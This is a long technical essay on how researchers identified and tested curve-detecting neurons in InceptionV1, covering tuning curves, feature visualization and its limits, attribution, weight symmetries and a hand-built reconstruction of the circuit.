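In both layers, the radial tuning curves have a second, smaller petal opposite the main one. A neuron that responds strongly to an arch also responds weakly to the same arch upside down. The group called these weak responses echoes. *Structuring Sparsity* links responses that repeat every half-turn to a pattern of activity shared by many neurons. The ten neurons in mixed3b have no echoes.

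A simple calculation makes the difference measurable. Mohan and colleagues summarise a tuning curve by treating each response as an arrow that points in the direction of the stimulus orientation and is as long as the response is strong. They add up the arrows and divide the length of the result by the total length of all of them. Their striped patterns look the same after a half-turn, so they double every angle first. A curve looks the same only after a full turn, so for curves one can use the angles as they are:

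S = | Σ r(θ) · e^(iθ) | / Σ r(θ)

Here r(θ) is the response to a curve at orientation θ, and the factor e^(iθ) gives the arrow its direction. A neuron that responds at only one orientation has S = 1. If a neuron responds only at two opposite orientations, with 10 at one and 2 at the other, the arrows partly cancel and S = 8/12, or about 0.67. If the two responses are equal, for example to an arch and a bowl, the arrows cancel completely and S = 0.

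Evidence from photographs and other methods supports the finding that mixed3b makes this distinction. The patches that most suppressed 3b:379 contained curves facing the wrong way, whereas in an echo such curves would activate the neuron. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) describes a method for finding features that are rotated or mirrored versions of each other. It reports that curve features in mixed3b match themselves only after a full turn, while a line feature in the same layer matches itself after half a turn.

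The radial tuning curves also show that the ten neurons form an unevenly spaced family. If they were evenly spaced, their preferred orientations would be 36° apart, but the plot for mixed3b has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Gorton's plots show gaps as well. Other neurons, which the group called double curve detectors, respond to curves at two quite different orientations and help fill the gaps. The claim that the ten neurons cover every orientation by themselves is therefore too strong, although the rotated photographs seemed to support it.

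Drawn curves are a poor guide to what neurons detect in mixed4a, the layer after mixed3b. When tested with them, neuron 4a:406 appears to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles for no obvious reason. Photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, and the group concluded that it is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. The tuning curve was accurate, but flat arcs could not show what the three responses had in common.

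### Stimuli that nobody thought to draw

Controlled drawings can be misleading even when a neuron's responses to them follow a simple rule. Pospisil and colleagues showed AlexNet 362 images of closed shapes that Pasupathy had used in earlier experiments on monkey neurons. They fitted each AlexNet neuron's responses with a model in which the neuron responds most to a certain curvature at a certain place on the outline. For neuron 113 in the second convolutional layer, the predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the actual responses. The neuron appeared to detect sharp points at the upper left of a shape.

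The researchers then searched 50,000 images for the photographs that activated the neuron most. These showed lines at a particular orientation, whether or not the lines ended in a point or belonged to the outline of an object. The neuron had responded most strongly to shapes with a point at the upper left because such shapes have long edges leading to the point. The set of drawings had the same defect as the photographs of clocks, because its points and long edges occurred together.

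This example is only partly relevant to the curve neurons. Pospisil and colleagues searched a whole layer for the neurons that best fitted their model, and such a search tends to find some that fit for the wrong reason. The Circuits group had already labeled its neurons using photographs and computed images before it drew its curves, so the drawings could have shown that the label was wrong. In AlexNet's third to fifth layers, the neurons that Pospisil and colleagues selected more often did respond to the outlines of objects in photographs.

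Even so, drawings may leave out much of what excites a neuron. For the ten best-fitting neurons in each layer, Pospisil and colleagues compared the strongest response to a photograph with the strongest to a drawn shape. In the second to fourth layers, the best photograph produced about twice the response of the best shape on average. In the last layer, where each neuron stands for one of the 1,000 labels, it produced more than eight times as much. The researchers suggested that neurons in later layers also respond to texture, colour and other properties that their plain white shapes lacked. Only two of the neurons responded more strongly to a drawn shape than to any photograph, and both responded to bright circular regions.

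Victor (2026), in *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli*, explains why testing a few properties separately is not enough to predict how a neuron responds to them together. If a neuron added up the effects of everything in the picture, an experimenter could measure each effect alone and predict the response to any combination. A nonlinear neuron can respond to a combination quite differently from what its responses to the parts suggest. Mixed3b comes after several layers with ReLU steps, so its neurons are nonlinear in this sense. Knowing how 3b:379 responds to a clean arc and to a patch of fur does not tell us how it responds to an arc drawn across fur.

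Curve neurons respond slightly more strongly to a curve with short lines at right angles to it, like the marks around a clock face, than to the curve alone. A grid of plain arcs varying only in orientation, radius, fill and colour would not have revealed this preference, and an experimenter would have had little reason to add the lines. The effect is easiest to see in images that a computer has optimized to excite the neurons, where the optimization adds the lines.

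## Images computed to excite a neuron, and what they show

A program can create an image that excites a neuron by starting with random noise and gradually changing the pixels until the neuron responds strongly. This technique, called feature visualization, requires no photographs and no prior guess about what the neuron detects.

### From noise to an image

Unlike training, feature visualization keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image. At each step, the program calculates the gradient of the neuron's response, which gives, for each pixel, how much the response would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It then changes every pixel a little in the direction that increases the response.

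The simple edge detector from the start has weights of −1, 0 and +1 in its three columns, so brightening a pixel in the right column raises the pre-activation, brightening one in the left column lowers it, and the middle column has no effect. Suppose a program starts with nine random greys and changes each pixel by 0.05 per step in whichever direction raises the pre-activation. Within 20 steps the left column will be black and the right column white, and the pre-activation will be 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, the highest possible value. The middle column will still contain its original noise, so not everything in a computed image helps to excite the neuron.

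The gradient for 3b:379 changes as the image changes, because several layers with ReLUs lie between the pixels and the neuron. If the starting noise doesn't activate the neuron, its ReLU outputs zero and still outputs zero after a tiny change to any pixel, so there is no gradient to follow. Optimizing the pre-activation, the neuron's value before the ReLU, avoids this.

Following the gradient without constraints mostly produces fine-grained noise that the network responds to strongly. *Feature Visualization* relates this noise to adversarial examples, images with small changes that make a network give wrong answers. Strides and pooling seem to cause part of the noise by making the gradient stronger at some pixels than at their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern.

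Researchers therefore constrain the image, a practice called regularization. Some penalize differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step, but this weakens real edges along with the noise. Others shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the neuron after these changes build up. A third approach limits the search to images that a separate model, trained on photographs, can generate. These images look the most realistic, but it can be hard to tell what came from the neuron and what from the other model.

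Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, then further shifts of up to 8 pixels, as well as rotations of up to 5°. The rotations help with curve neurons because an image that must excite the neuron at many slightly different angles can't depend on one of the wisps seen with drawn arcs.

One optimized image may show only one of several things that excite a neuron. To look for others, the program can optimize several images together and reward differences between them. For images I_1 to I_n, it then maximises

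Σ_m h(T(I_m)) − λ · Σ_m R(I_m) + μ · D

Here h is the neuron's response, either at one position or averaged over all positions, T is the random shift, rotation and rescaling, and R is a penalty for noise. The numbers λ and μ set the strength of the last two terms. D is the diversity term:

D = − Σ_m Σ_(n≠m) cos(G_m, G_n)

G_m(k, l) = Σ_(x,y) a_k(x, y) · a_l(x, y)

G_m is a table with an entry for every pair of neurons in a layer, and an entry is large when both neurons are active at the same places in image m. The cosine is 1 when two tables are proportional and lower otherwise. Each entry sums over all positions, so moving a curve to another corner barely changes the table.

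The diversity term can correct a mistaken label. For neuron 143 in mixed4a, a single optimized image suggests that the neuron responds to the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. The diverse set includes images without eyes, which suggests that the neuron responds mainly to fur. Photographs broadly confirm this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to fur. But the diversity term can also introduce unrelated details, including eyes, so an unexpected object in a diverse set does not prove that the neuron has a second function.

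### Curves with short lines across them

The images optimized for the ten curve neurons always contained curves, even with the diversity term. If a neuron responded about equally to curves and to something else, some of the images would probably have shown the other thing. This is good evidence that the neurons are not polysemantic the way 4e:55 is. The two sides of each curve have bright, opposite hues, which fits the neurons' stronger response when the colour changes across the boundary.

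The short perpendicular lines in these images look like the teeth of a comb. The Circuits group called the effect combing and found it in curve neurons from many networks, including some trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. It also occurs in neurons that detect straight lines. Another team used a similar method on a neuron in a macaque's V4, an area of the visual cortex. One of the strongest stimuli was a circular shape with lines pointing outwards, which the Circuits group considered weak evidence for combing in brains.

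Nobody has established why combing occurs. One hypothesis is that many curves in the modern world have perpendicular lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock. Another is that combing lets the network use curve neurons to help detect fur. A third is that perpendicular lines contrast with the curve more than a plain background does, because their orientation differs as much as possible from the curve's.

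Combing could also be a side effect of how the network builds its detectors. A line detector has to distinguish a single line from a repeating texture of parallel lines, so parallel lines nearby should reduce its response. The network could do this by giving the detector a little input from neurons that respond to perpendicular lines. Parallel lines would turn those neurons off and remove the input. Since those neurons' activations can't fall below zero, there would be a limit to how much parallel lines could reduce the detector's response.

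The last two hypotheses apply equally to straight lines and curves, so the combing in line neurons is weak evidence for them. It doesn't rule out the first, because rulers, fences and railway tracks also have regular cross-lines. A more direct test would be to train a network on images without such objects and see whether combing still appears.

### Tracing an activation back to earlier neurons

There are several competing methods of attribution, but for a single layer the calculation is simple. Each term in the weighted sum that gives the pre-activation is the contribution of one earlier neuron at one place:

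contribution of neuron k at (i, j) = w_c(i, j, k) · a_k(x + i, y + j)

Suppose a neuron in mixed3a that detects similar curves has an activation of 50 and a weight of 4, so it contributes 200. A neuron that detects opposing curves has an activation of 20 and a weight of −5, so it contributes −100. A third neuron responds strongly to the numerals on a clock, with an activation of 60, but its weight is only 0.1, so it contributes 6. With a bias of −40, the pre-activation is 66. The third neuron has the highest activation but almost no effect on the total, because its weight is so small.

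If the calculation is linear, the contributions and the bias add up to exactly the pre-activation. Linearity is a slight simplification for the curve neurons, because Szegedy and colleagues placed a small compressing layer, with its own ReLU, between mixed3a and the 5 × 5 patch. The pre-activation is therefore exactly linear in that layer's output, but only approximately linear in the activations of mixed3a.

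A single activation of 3b:379 has 6,400 contributions, from 256 neurons at 25 positions, which is too many to read as a list. The group therefore used feature visualization again to compute an image that excites the neurons of mixed3a in proportion to their contributions. If 3b:379 were a clock detector, these images should show hands and numerals as well as the rim. The group concluded from them that the curves in the photographs made the neuron fire, not other things that often appear with curves.

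This is much better evidence than the clock photographs alone, but the group traced the activation back by only one layer, and the label "curve" for a neuron in mixed3a depends on the same kinds of evidence as the label for 3b:379. The group also used the absolute values of the contributions, so the images don't distinguish what excited the neuron from what inhibited it.

The images can also contain lines that are not in the photograph. When the group used attribution to trace curves in photographs, the results were fairly clean but had strong combing, which the group described as unwanted. The images are therefore not ideal for rechecking the hand-labelled photographs, which requires deciding whether a barely visible line is really there.

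### A sufficient cause, but perhaps not the usual one

*Feature Visualization* argues that optimization separates the causes of a neuron's response from things that merely accompany them. The Circuits group used the same argument to claim that curves cause the neuron's response, since running the network "in reverse" produces a curve.

The argument is partly convincing. An image that starts as noise contains neither the rim of a clock nor its numerals, and the program should add numerals only if they increase the response. So if the image ends up containing a curve and strongly excites the neuron, a pattern of that kind is enough to excite it. By the same reasoning, the small perpendicular lines also excite the neuron, though less strongly.

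A pattern that is sufficient to excite a neuron isn't necessarily the only cause of its activation, or the most common one. Suppose a neuron activates at 1,000 for curves and 100 for fur, and fur is 50 times as common. Optimization would produce a curve every time, but fur would contribute five times as much to the neuron's total activation. The diversity term might not reveal the response to fur, because every image in the set still has to excite the neuron strongly. The Circuits group recognised this problem and said there was no substitute for examining how the neuron responds to photographs.

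### Can people predict activations from these images?

If computed images explain a neuron, people who have seen them should be able to predict what else will excite it. Borowski and colleagues tested this with neurons from many layers of InceptionV1. They showed ten participants images that strongly excited a neuron and images that it responded to least. These were either computed images or photographs. The participants then chose which of two new photographs would excite the neuron.

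Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with computed images and 92% of the time with photographs. When they answered correctly, they were on average about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was larger, with 72% accuracy for computed images and 91% for photographs. Many articles present a neuron with only one strongly activating image. In that format, accuracy was about 64% for computed images and 73% for photographs.

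One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage because the participants had to make predictions about photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that the whole purpose of the method is to explain responses to natural images. That is a fair answer if the aim is prediction, but people can predict correctly for the wrong reason. Someone who has seen nine clocks and believes that 3b:379 detects clocks will correctly choose a tenth clock over a photograph without curves. The experiment therefore can't show which kind of image better helps people distinguish the cause of a neuron's response from something that accompanies it.

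According to the project's web page, comments on this study, including some from Olah, prompted a second study that addressed causes more directly. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two copies of photographs that strongly excited a neuron and covered part of each copy with a plain square 90 pixels wide. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. For each kind of reference image, 50 online participants judged which copy excited the neuron more.

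| Images that participants saw first | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| none | close to 50% | 60% |
| computed images | 82% | 67% |
| photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| a mixture of both | not tested | 66–67% |

Computed images helped, but no more than photographs. The seven-point gain over seeing no images may overstate the value of computed images. Simply choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden gave the right answer 63% of the time, as did choosing the copy in which the square hid the part with less contrast.

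The result is limited evidence about curve neurons, because Zimmermann and colleagues sampled neurons from two branches of InceptionV1 other than the 5 × 5 branch, which contains the curve neurons of mixed3b. Their square was also almost as wide as a curve neuron's receptive field. It could hide a clock's rim, hands and numerals together, so the task required people to locate the important pattern but not to identify which part of it mattered. A smaller square that covered only the rim or only the numerals would better test "curve" against "clock".

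Experiments have given little support to two defences of feature visualization. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that the method would never provide a complete understanding by itself and should be one tool among several, but participants in the covering task who saw both computed images and photographs did no better than those who saw only one kind. The Circuits group has also described reading these images as something of a skill, but Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and other people, and the covering study's two first authors did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants when they tried the task themselves.

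A more persuasive defence is that both studies measured what people can infer from a handful of images in a few seconds. The Circuits group spent months on ten neurons and used the images to form hypotheses, which it then tested in other ways. Poor performance on a quick task shows that the images are not self-explanatory, but it doesn't show that the curve label is wrong.

### Networks built to produce misleading images

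A harder problem for the method is that a neuron's computed image may be unrelated to what it does with photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, deliberately built networks in which this happens. In one of these, neuron A responds to feathers in photographs, but optimizing an image to excite it produces a doughnut. The trick requires an existing feather neuron F, an existing doughnut neuron D, and a small classifier that outputs e = 1 for photographs and e = 0 for computed images, including the noise from which they start:

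B = max(0, D − k · e)

C = max(0, F − k · (1 − e))

A = B + C

The constant k is very large. For a photograph, e = 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During optimization, e = 0, so C is zero and A equals D, and the gradient comes entirely from the doughnut neuron. Geirhos and colleagues repeated this circuit to change the visualizations of every neuron in InceptionV1's last layer, and with a small modification they made neurons' visualizations show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.7% because the classifier occasionally mistook a photograph for a computed image.

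For their second method, which needs no classifier, they added a unit to each of 512 neurons in one layer of ResNet-50. Each unit had a bias so negative that photographs never activated it, so the network's accuracy did not change. Computed images usually excite neurons much more than photographs do, enough to activate the added units. The units then determined what the visualizations looked like, and all 512 were nearly identical.

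These examples show that an image computed to excite a neuron can be completely unrelated to the neuron's normal behaviour. They don't suggest that the curve neurons are fakes, because nobody planted such circuits in InceptionV1. The drawn arcs offer some protection against the second trick. Some training photographs probably excite a curve neuron as much as the best drawing does, so a unit that is silent for all photographs would probably be silent for the drawings too.

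To find out whether ordinary networks have a similar problem, Geirhos and colleagues computed images for the last layer of an unmodified InceptionV1, in which each neuron stands for a known class. They compared the activations that these images caused in every earlier layer with those caused by photographs of the same class. If r is the average correlation between two sets of activations, their measure is

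s = (r_visualization − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r_visualization compares computed images with photographs of the same class, r_same compares photographs of the same class with each other, and r_different compares photographs of different classes. The score is 1 if a computed image of a cat resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does. The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The researchers concluded that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.

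That conclusion is too broad for a neuron in mixed3b, which is only a few layers from the pixels. An image computed to excite a cat neuron has to pass through the whole network, and there may be many ways to excite that neuron without resembling a cat at every stage. The equivalent test for a curve neuron would compare the mixed3a activations caused by its computed image with those caused by photographs of curves. Attribution provides part of this comparison by indicating that earlier curve-related neurons also drive 3b:379 in photographs.

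Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about what can be learned from a neuron's most and least exciting images. For example, two neurons might respond only to the brightness of one pixel, with an activation of 0 for black and 1 for white. The first stays near 0 until the pixel is almost white, while the second rises to nearly 1 as soon as the pixel is slightly brighter than black. Their most and least exciting images are identical, but for a mid-grey pixel the first neuron's activation is near 0 and the second's is near 1. Any prediction for mid-grey based only on those images must be wrong by about half the range for at least one of the neurons.

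The theorem extends this to neural networks in general: without further knowledge of the neuron, its extremes don't even guarantee a correct guess about whether a new image will bring it closer to its maximum or its minimum. There are exceptions, such as neurons whose response is known to change only slowly as the image changes. But the theorem is about guarantees in the worst case, and the Circuits group also used photographs and drawn curves to cover the range between the extremes.

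Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore rather than to confirm, and always combining it with other methods. The Circuits group used it to confirm, offering the computed images as evidence of causality in its case for curve detectors. The drawn curves are stronger evidence of causality, because the experimenters chose which property to vary before they saw the response.

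### Patterns that suppress a neuron

Computed images of this kind also leave out whatever reduces a neuron's response. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. By their definition, a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation:

f(image with the concept) < f(image without the concept)

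A neuron that fires when a concept is missing needs a negative weight from something that detects the concept, and positive input from another pattern or from the bias. Hesse and colleagues built a small network with an output that subtracts right-to-left motion from left-to-right motion, a calculation modelled on motion detection in flies. The sequence that excited this output most showed only left-to-right motion. Nothing in it indicated that motion in the other direction would suppress the response.

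Their remedy is to search for the least exciting image as well, using the pre-activation z:

I_min = argmin_I z(I)

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had already computed images that minimise a neuron's activation, mainly to show a wider range of its behaviour. Hesse and colleagues argue that such images are a necessary part of the explanation. Three participants in the experiments of Borowski and colleagues would probably agree, since they said that the least activating images had played an important role in their choices.

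To see how common suppression is, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 photographs that most excited each neuron in the last stage of ResNet-50 and pasted a small patch from another photograph into one corner of each. The average activation was 0.18 without a patch and 0.16 with a random patch, but only 0.03 with a patch that the neuron responded to least. The difference between the two kinds of patch was statistically significant for 2,036 of the 2,048 neurons.

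The effect was much smaller at a depth comparable to the curve neurons' depth. In the stage of ResNet-50 with the same grid size as mixed3b, random patches gave an average of 0.45 and suppressive patches 0.38. These averages cover all neurons, so they don't rule out strong suppression in a particular family.

Suppressing a neuron can also change the network's answer. For each correctly classified photograph, Hesse and colleagues found the neuron most important to the answer and pasted in eight patches that suppressed it. The answer changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch that suppresses one neuron may contain an object that excites others. When the researchers prevented any neuron's activation from rising, the answer changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Most of the original effect therefore seems to have come from the patches exciting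 other neurons.

The phrase "encodes the absence" may be stronger than the definition supports. Under that definition, a neuron encodes the absence of any pattern that lowers its activation, whether or not later layers use the signal to determine that something is missing. It is simpler to say that some patterns inhibit a curve neuron.

Opposing curves suppress the curve neurons through negative weights from mixed3a. An image optimized to excite such a neuron can't show this, because adding an opposing curve would lower the response. Someone who had seen only that image might not realize that an opposing arc in the receptive field could keep the neuron from firing even when a suitable arc is present.

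Attribution also misses suppressing patterns if researchers apply it only to photographs that excite the neuron. If a photograph contains one suitable arc and no opposing curve, the neurons that detect opposing curves are probably inactive, so their contributions are zero however negative their weights are. Hesse and colleagues therefore also calculate attributions for images that contain the suppressing pattern. For 3b:379, these would include photographs of curves facing the wrong way, which leave the neuron inactive but produce large negative contributions.

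## How the weights compute a curve, and the version built by hand

The negative weights from opposing curves are part of a larger pattern, which the Circuits group traced from mixed3b back to the pixels. Attributions multiply weights by activations, so they change with every picture, but the weights stay the same. A researcher who understands the weights can predict how a neuron will respond to pictures that nobody has tried. Newer work still relies on weights being the same for every input. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), for example, uses them to find the links between concepts in vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

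A weight means little until we know what the two neurons it connects respond to. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare the problem to reading a compiled program, where someone first has to name the stored values. They mostly used feature visualizations as names. Each layer's labels therefore depend on the previous layer's, except in the first layer, whose inputs are pixels.

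### From edges to early curves

The first layer, conv2d0, consists mainly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters. The weights of a Gabor filter form a few parallel stripes, alternately positive and negative, that fade towards the border of the patch. The three-column edge detector described earlier is a crude version of one. A Gabor filter responds only when an edge has the correct orientation and position and is brighter on the correct side.

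The next layer, conv2d1, removes some of these restrictions. Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite weights, and conv2d1 has neurons that add the two together. Without its bias, the crude edge detector gives 2.4 for an edge that is bright on the right and −2.4 for the reverse. Its partner gives −2.4 and 2.4. After the ReLU, exactly one of the two is active in each case, so a neuron that adds them outputs 2.4 both times. In general,

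max(0, z) + max(0, −z) = |z|

These neurons, called complex Gabor detectors, respond to an edge whichever side is bright. They also tolerate small shifts, because each filter detects edges in some places its partner misses.

Each neuron in conv2d2 takes in a patch of 3 × 3 positions, so it can respond to how edges are arranged. When edge detectors with the same orientation are active at neighboring positions along that orientation, they indicate a line. If the orientation turns slightly from each position to the next, they indicate a tiny curve. About a quarter of the neurons in this layer are line detectors.

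Line detectors also use colour. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that line detectors receive positive weights from neurons that detect a change of colour across the line, and negative weights from neurons that detect a change along it. The pattern is the same for all hues. The curve neurons' preference for different colours on their two sides may begin here.

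Lines and tiny curves then combine into the early curve detectors of mixed3a, which combine with lines to form the full curve detectors of mixed3b. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) suggest that the nested-curve neurons in conv2d2 help later neurons respond to a wide range of radii, since a nest contains arcs of several sizes. They also think that the combed-edge neurons in the same layer, which later curve detectors use as inputs, contribute to combing.

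### The grid of weights between two curve detectors

A neuron in the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3b has 25 weights for each neuron in mixed3a, one for each position in the patch. A researcher can display these weights as a small grid, with one colour for positive weights and another for negative.

Olah and colleagues examined the grids of weights between early and full curve detectors. When the two detectors have the same preferred orientation, the positive weights form a curve, and the weights around it are close to zero or slightly negative. The full detector thus adds up evidence from several points along an arc, where the evidence at each point is a smaller curve tangent to the arc. When the two detectors have opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative.

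A simplified neuron with only three positions along the arc shows the effect. At each position it has a weight of +1 for the matching early detector and −1 for the opposing one, and its bias is −1. If e_p and o_p are the activations of the two early detectors at position p, then

z = (e_1 + e_2 + e_3) − (o_1 + o_2 + o_3) − 1

Suppose two early detectors each have an activation of 1 for their preferred curve and 0.2 for the opposite one, since neurons in mixed3a have echoes. A straight line activates both detectors at 0.5.

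| Picture | Matching detector, each position | Opposing detector, each position | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matching curve | 1 | 0.2 | 3 − 0.6 − 1 = 1.4 | 1.4 |
| flipped curve | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 − 3 − 1 = −3.4 | 0 |
| straight line | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 − 1.5 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| blank patch | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The flipped curve produces a much lower pre-activation than the blank patch. The responses of 3b:379 to photographs followed the same order, so the negative weights explain a result that the group obtained without examining the weights.

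The negative weights could also explain why the echoes disappear in mixed3b. The bias alone couldn't remove them, because a strong enough flipped curve would overcome it. If all the early activations were ten times larger, the flipped curve would give a neuron without negative weights a pre-activation of 6 − 1 = 5, and the neuron would fire. With the negative weights, the pre-activation is 6 − 30 − 1 = −25, so the neuron does not fire.

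Real curve neurons respond slightly to straight edges, but the simplified neuron does not, probably because it lacks the line detectors that feed into the real ones. If it also had a weight of +0.5 at each position for a line detector, and a straight line activated that detector at 1, the pre-activation for the line would rise from −1 to 0.5. The neuron would then respond weakly to lines and still strongly to curves. This supports the group's view that weak responses to edges are a natural extension of curve detection, because both come from the same inputs.

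In the real grids, the positive weights are often stronger at one end of the arc when the early detector's orientation differs slightly from the full detector's. The five positions across the grid span 32 pixels from the first centre to the last, and a curve with a radius of 60 pixels turns by about 31° over that distance, so an early detector rotated slightly clockwise fits one end of the arc better than the other. Nobody designed the network to account for this, and there would be little reason for the weights to follow the geometry of a curve so closely if the labels "early curve" and "curve" were wrong. The pattern is therefore good evidence that the labels describe something real.

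### One description for the whole family

The ten curve neurons use nearly the same weights, rotated to match the curve each one prefers, so a researcher doesn't have to decipher ten separate circuits. For example, a neuron that prefers arches has positive weights from early arch detectors, arranged in an arch. In a neuron that prefers bowls, the positive weights form a bowl and come from early bowl detectors.

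This is a case of equivariance, which means that transforming the input changes the output in a corresponding way. For a function f and a transformation g,

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Here f(x) is the list of activations of the ten curve neurons at one point in a picture. The g on the left rotates the picture around that point, and the g on the right moves each activation to the neuron whose preferred orientation is rotated by the same amount. A convolutional network has this property for shifts because it uses the same weights at every position, but nothing in the design of InceptionV1 requires it for rotations.

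Equivariance of the activations comes from a symmetry of the weights. Let W(i, j; α → β) be the weight at grid position (i, j) from an early curve detector with orientation α to a full one with orientation β. If R rotates grid positions by an angle θ, then

W(i, j; α → β) = W(R(i, j); α + θ → β + θ)

Apart from rotation, the grid of weights between two detectors depends only on the angle between them. Ten evenly spaced orientations in each layer would give 100 grids, but only ten would be different after allowing for rotation, one for each relative angle. The earlier layers also contain rotated families, and across the whole curve circuit equivariance reduces how much someone has to understand by a factor of about 50.

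The symmetry is only approximate. Olah and colleagues illustrated it with four curve detectors chosen for their clean weights and spaced 90° apart. A square grid fits onto itself after a quarter turn, but not after a turn of 36°, so most of the ten neurons can't have exactly rotated weights. The family's orientations are also unevenly spaced. The researchers warn that one member of a family may have slightly different connections or an exception of its own, which someone who studied only the shared pattern would miss.

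*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for why training produces such symmetries. Its main assumption is that the parameters are identifiable, which roughly means that a network's outputs determine its weights, apart from trivial changes such as the order of neurons in a layer. Suppose a network gives the same outputs for rotated pictures. Rotating all its first-layer filters instead would also leave the outputs unchanged. If the parameters are identifiable, the rotated filters must be the originals in a different order, so the filters come in rotated sets. Mathematicians have proved identifiability for a large class of networks, but for others it remains a conjecture.

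InceptionV1 meets the first condition only roughly, because most photographs have a right way up. This fits Olah and colleagues' observation that in the middle layers, rotated families become less prominent and pairs of mirror-image neurons become common. A dog may face left or right in a photograph but is seldom upside down, whereas a small piece of curved edge can have any orientation.

The group also tested whether its families would appear in a network that had to be equivariant. It trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1 on ImageNet and forced half the neurons to have 16 rotated copies. The model classified images very badly, which the group attributed to a lack of tuning, but its mixed3b layer contained curve detectors, as well as boundary and parted-fur detectors like those in InceptionV1. The group counted this as a successful prediction. The result is evidence that curves are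 natural for such a layer to detect, but it can't show that InceptionV1's own neurons are rotated copies, because the new model was required to have them.

### Setting the weights by hand

To test its account, the group built curve detectors without any training. One researcher chose the weights without consulting InceptionV1's. Olah and colleagues call this a cleanroom reimplementation, a term for writing a program from a description of what another program does, without copying its code. In his 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah says the result had hundreds of neurons in five layers, and that a small Python program filled in the weights. Equivariance helps explain why a small program could be enough, since one rule can produce every member of a family.

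The hand-built network has about 50,000 parameters. In InceptionV1, about 300,000 weights can affect the ten curve neurons, based on the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues give. Despite these large counts, the group's description of the algorithm is short. Gabor filters form simple lines, these form longer lines and early curves, and the lines and early curves form full curves. At each step, the positive weights lie along the tangent of the shape that the next neuron detects.

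In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the two networks by showing both the same drawn curves. The hand-built neurons responded roughly as InceptionV1's did over a range of orientations and radii. Each responded most strongly to one orientation and still responded when the radius changed. But unlike the originals, the hand-built neurons were not robust to changes in colour and texture.

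Someone who reads a circuit from a diagram can easily come up with a plausible explanation that wouldn't work. In the simplified neuron above, for example, positive weights from matching detectors seem sufficient, but calculating the response to a strong flipped curve shows that they aren't. Building the network by hand exposes such mistakes, because the researcher has to choose every number and can see whether the algorithm fails. This one worked, so the described steps are sufficient to detect curves in simple drawings.

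The group's algorithm explains why the curve neurons prefer certain orientations but not why they are insensitive to colour and texture. That insensitivity must depend on something the hand-built version lacks. *Curve Circuits* mentions in its contributions note that shape neurons gradually incorporate input from texture neurons and other neurons for surface properties, and those connections may be the missing part. If so, they are necessary, because a detector that works only on plain drawings would be of little use for classifying photographs.

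### What the reconstruction leaves unexplained

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), a philosophical work on explaining AI systems, draws a stronger conclusion from the experiment, arguing that the close resemblance between the two sets of neurons indicates that the group's analysis accurately describes how the original circuit is organised. The resemblance alone doesn't establish this, because different networks can behave alike for different reasons.

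A recent example is *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), in which a language model sets a network's weights directly, guided by a description of the task. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, wrote game-playing networks this way that outperformed networks trained for 100 million steps. But written weights can look very different from trained ones. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) rebuilt 21 networks that a language model had written for language tasks, and found that 99% of the parameters were exactly zero and 95% of the rest were small integers or powers of two. A trained network with the same abilities would be unlikely to have such weights.

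The case for the curve circuit is stronger than this comparison suggests, because the group didn't rely on matching behaviour alone. It had already found the pattern of tangent curves in InceptionV1's own weights, and the reconstruction showed that such a pattern can detect curves. It is still uncertain how much of the original neurons' behaviour comes from other connections.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* separates two questions that bear on this. The article measures how much of a network's output m remains when only the proposed circuit C is active, compared with the full network G and an empty circuit:

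faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

To test whether the circuit is necessary, the researchers instead remove C and measure how much of the output is lost. For one vision transformer, their circuits scored 94% on the first measure and 99.6% on the second, averaged over circuits of different sizes, while randomly chosen circuits scored 30% and 78%. The high random score on the second measure shows that removing almost any large set of parts can make a network fail, so failure alone is weak evidence that a circuit contains the right parts. The hand-built curve network provides neither measurement because its neurons are not part of InceptionV1.

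One possible source of error is the small compressing layer between mixed3a and the 5 × 5 patch. In the design by Szegedy and colleagues, the 256 neurons of mixed3a feed 32 intermediate channels, and only these feed the curve neurons. The grids that the group displays come from multiplying the two sets of weights together:

w(i, j, k) = Σ_m v(i, j, m) · u(m, k)

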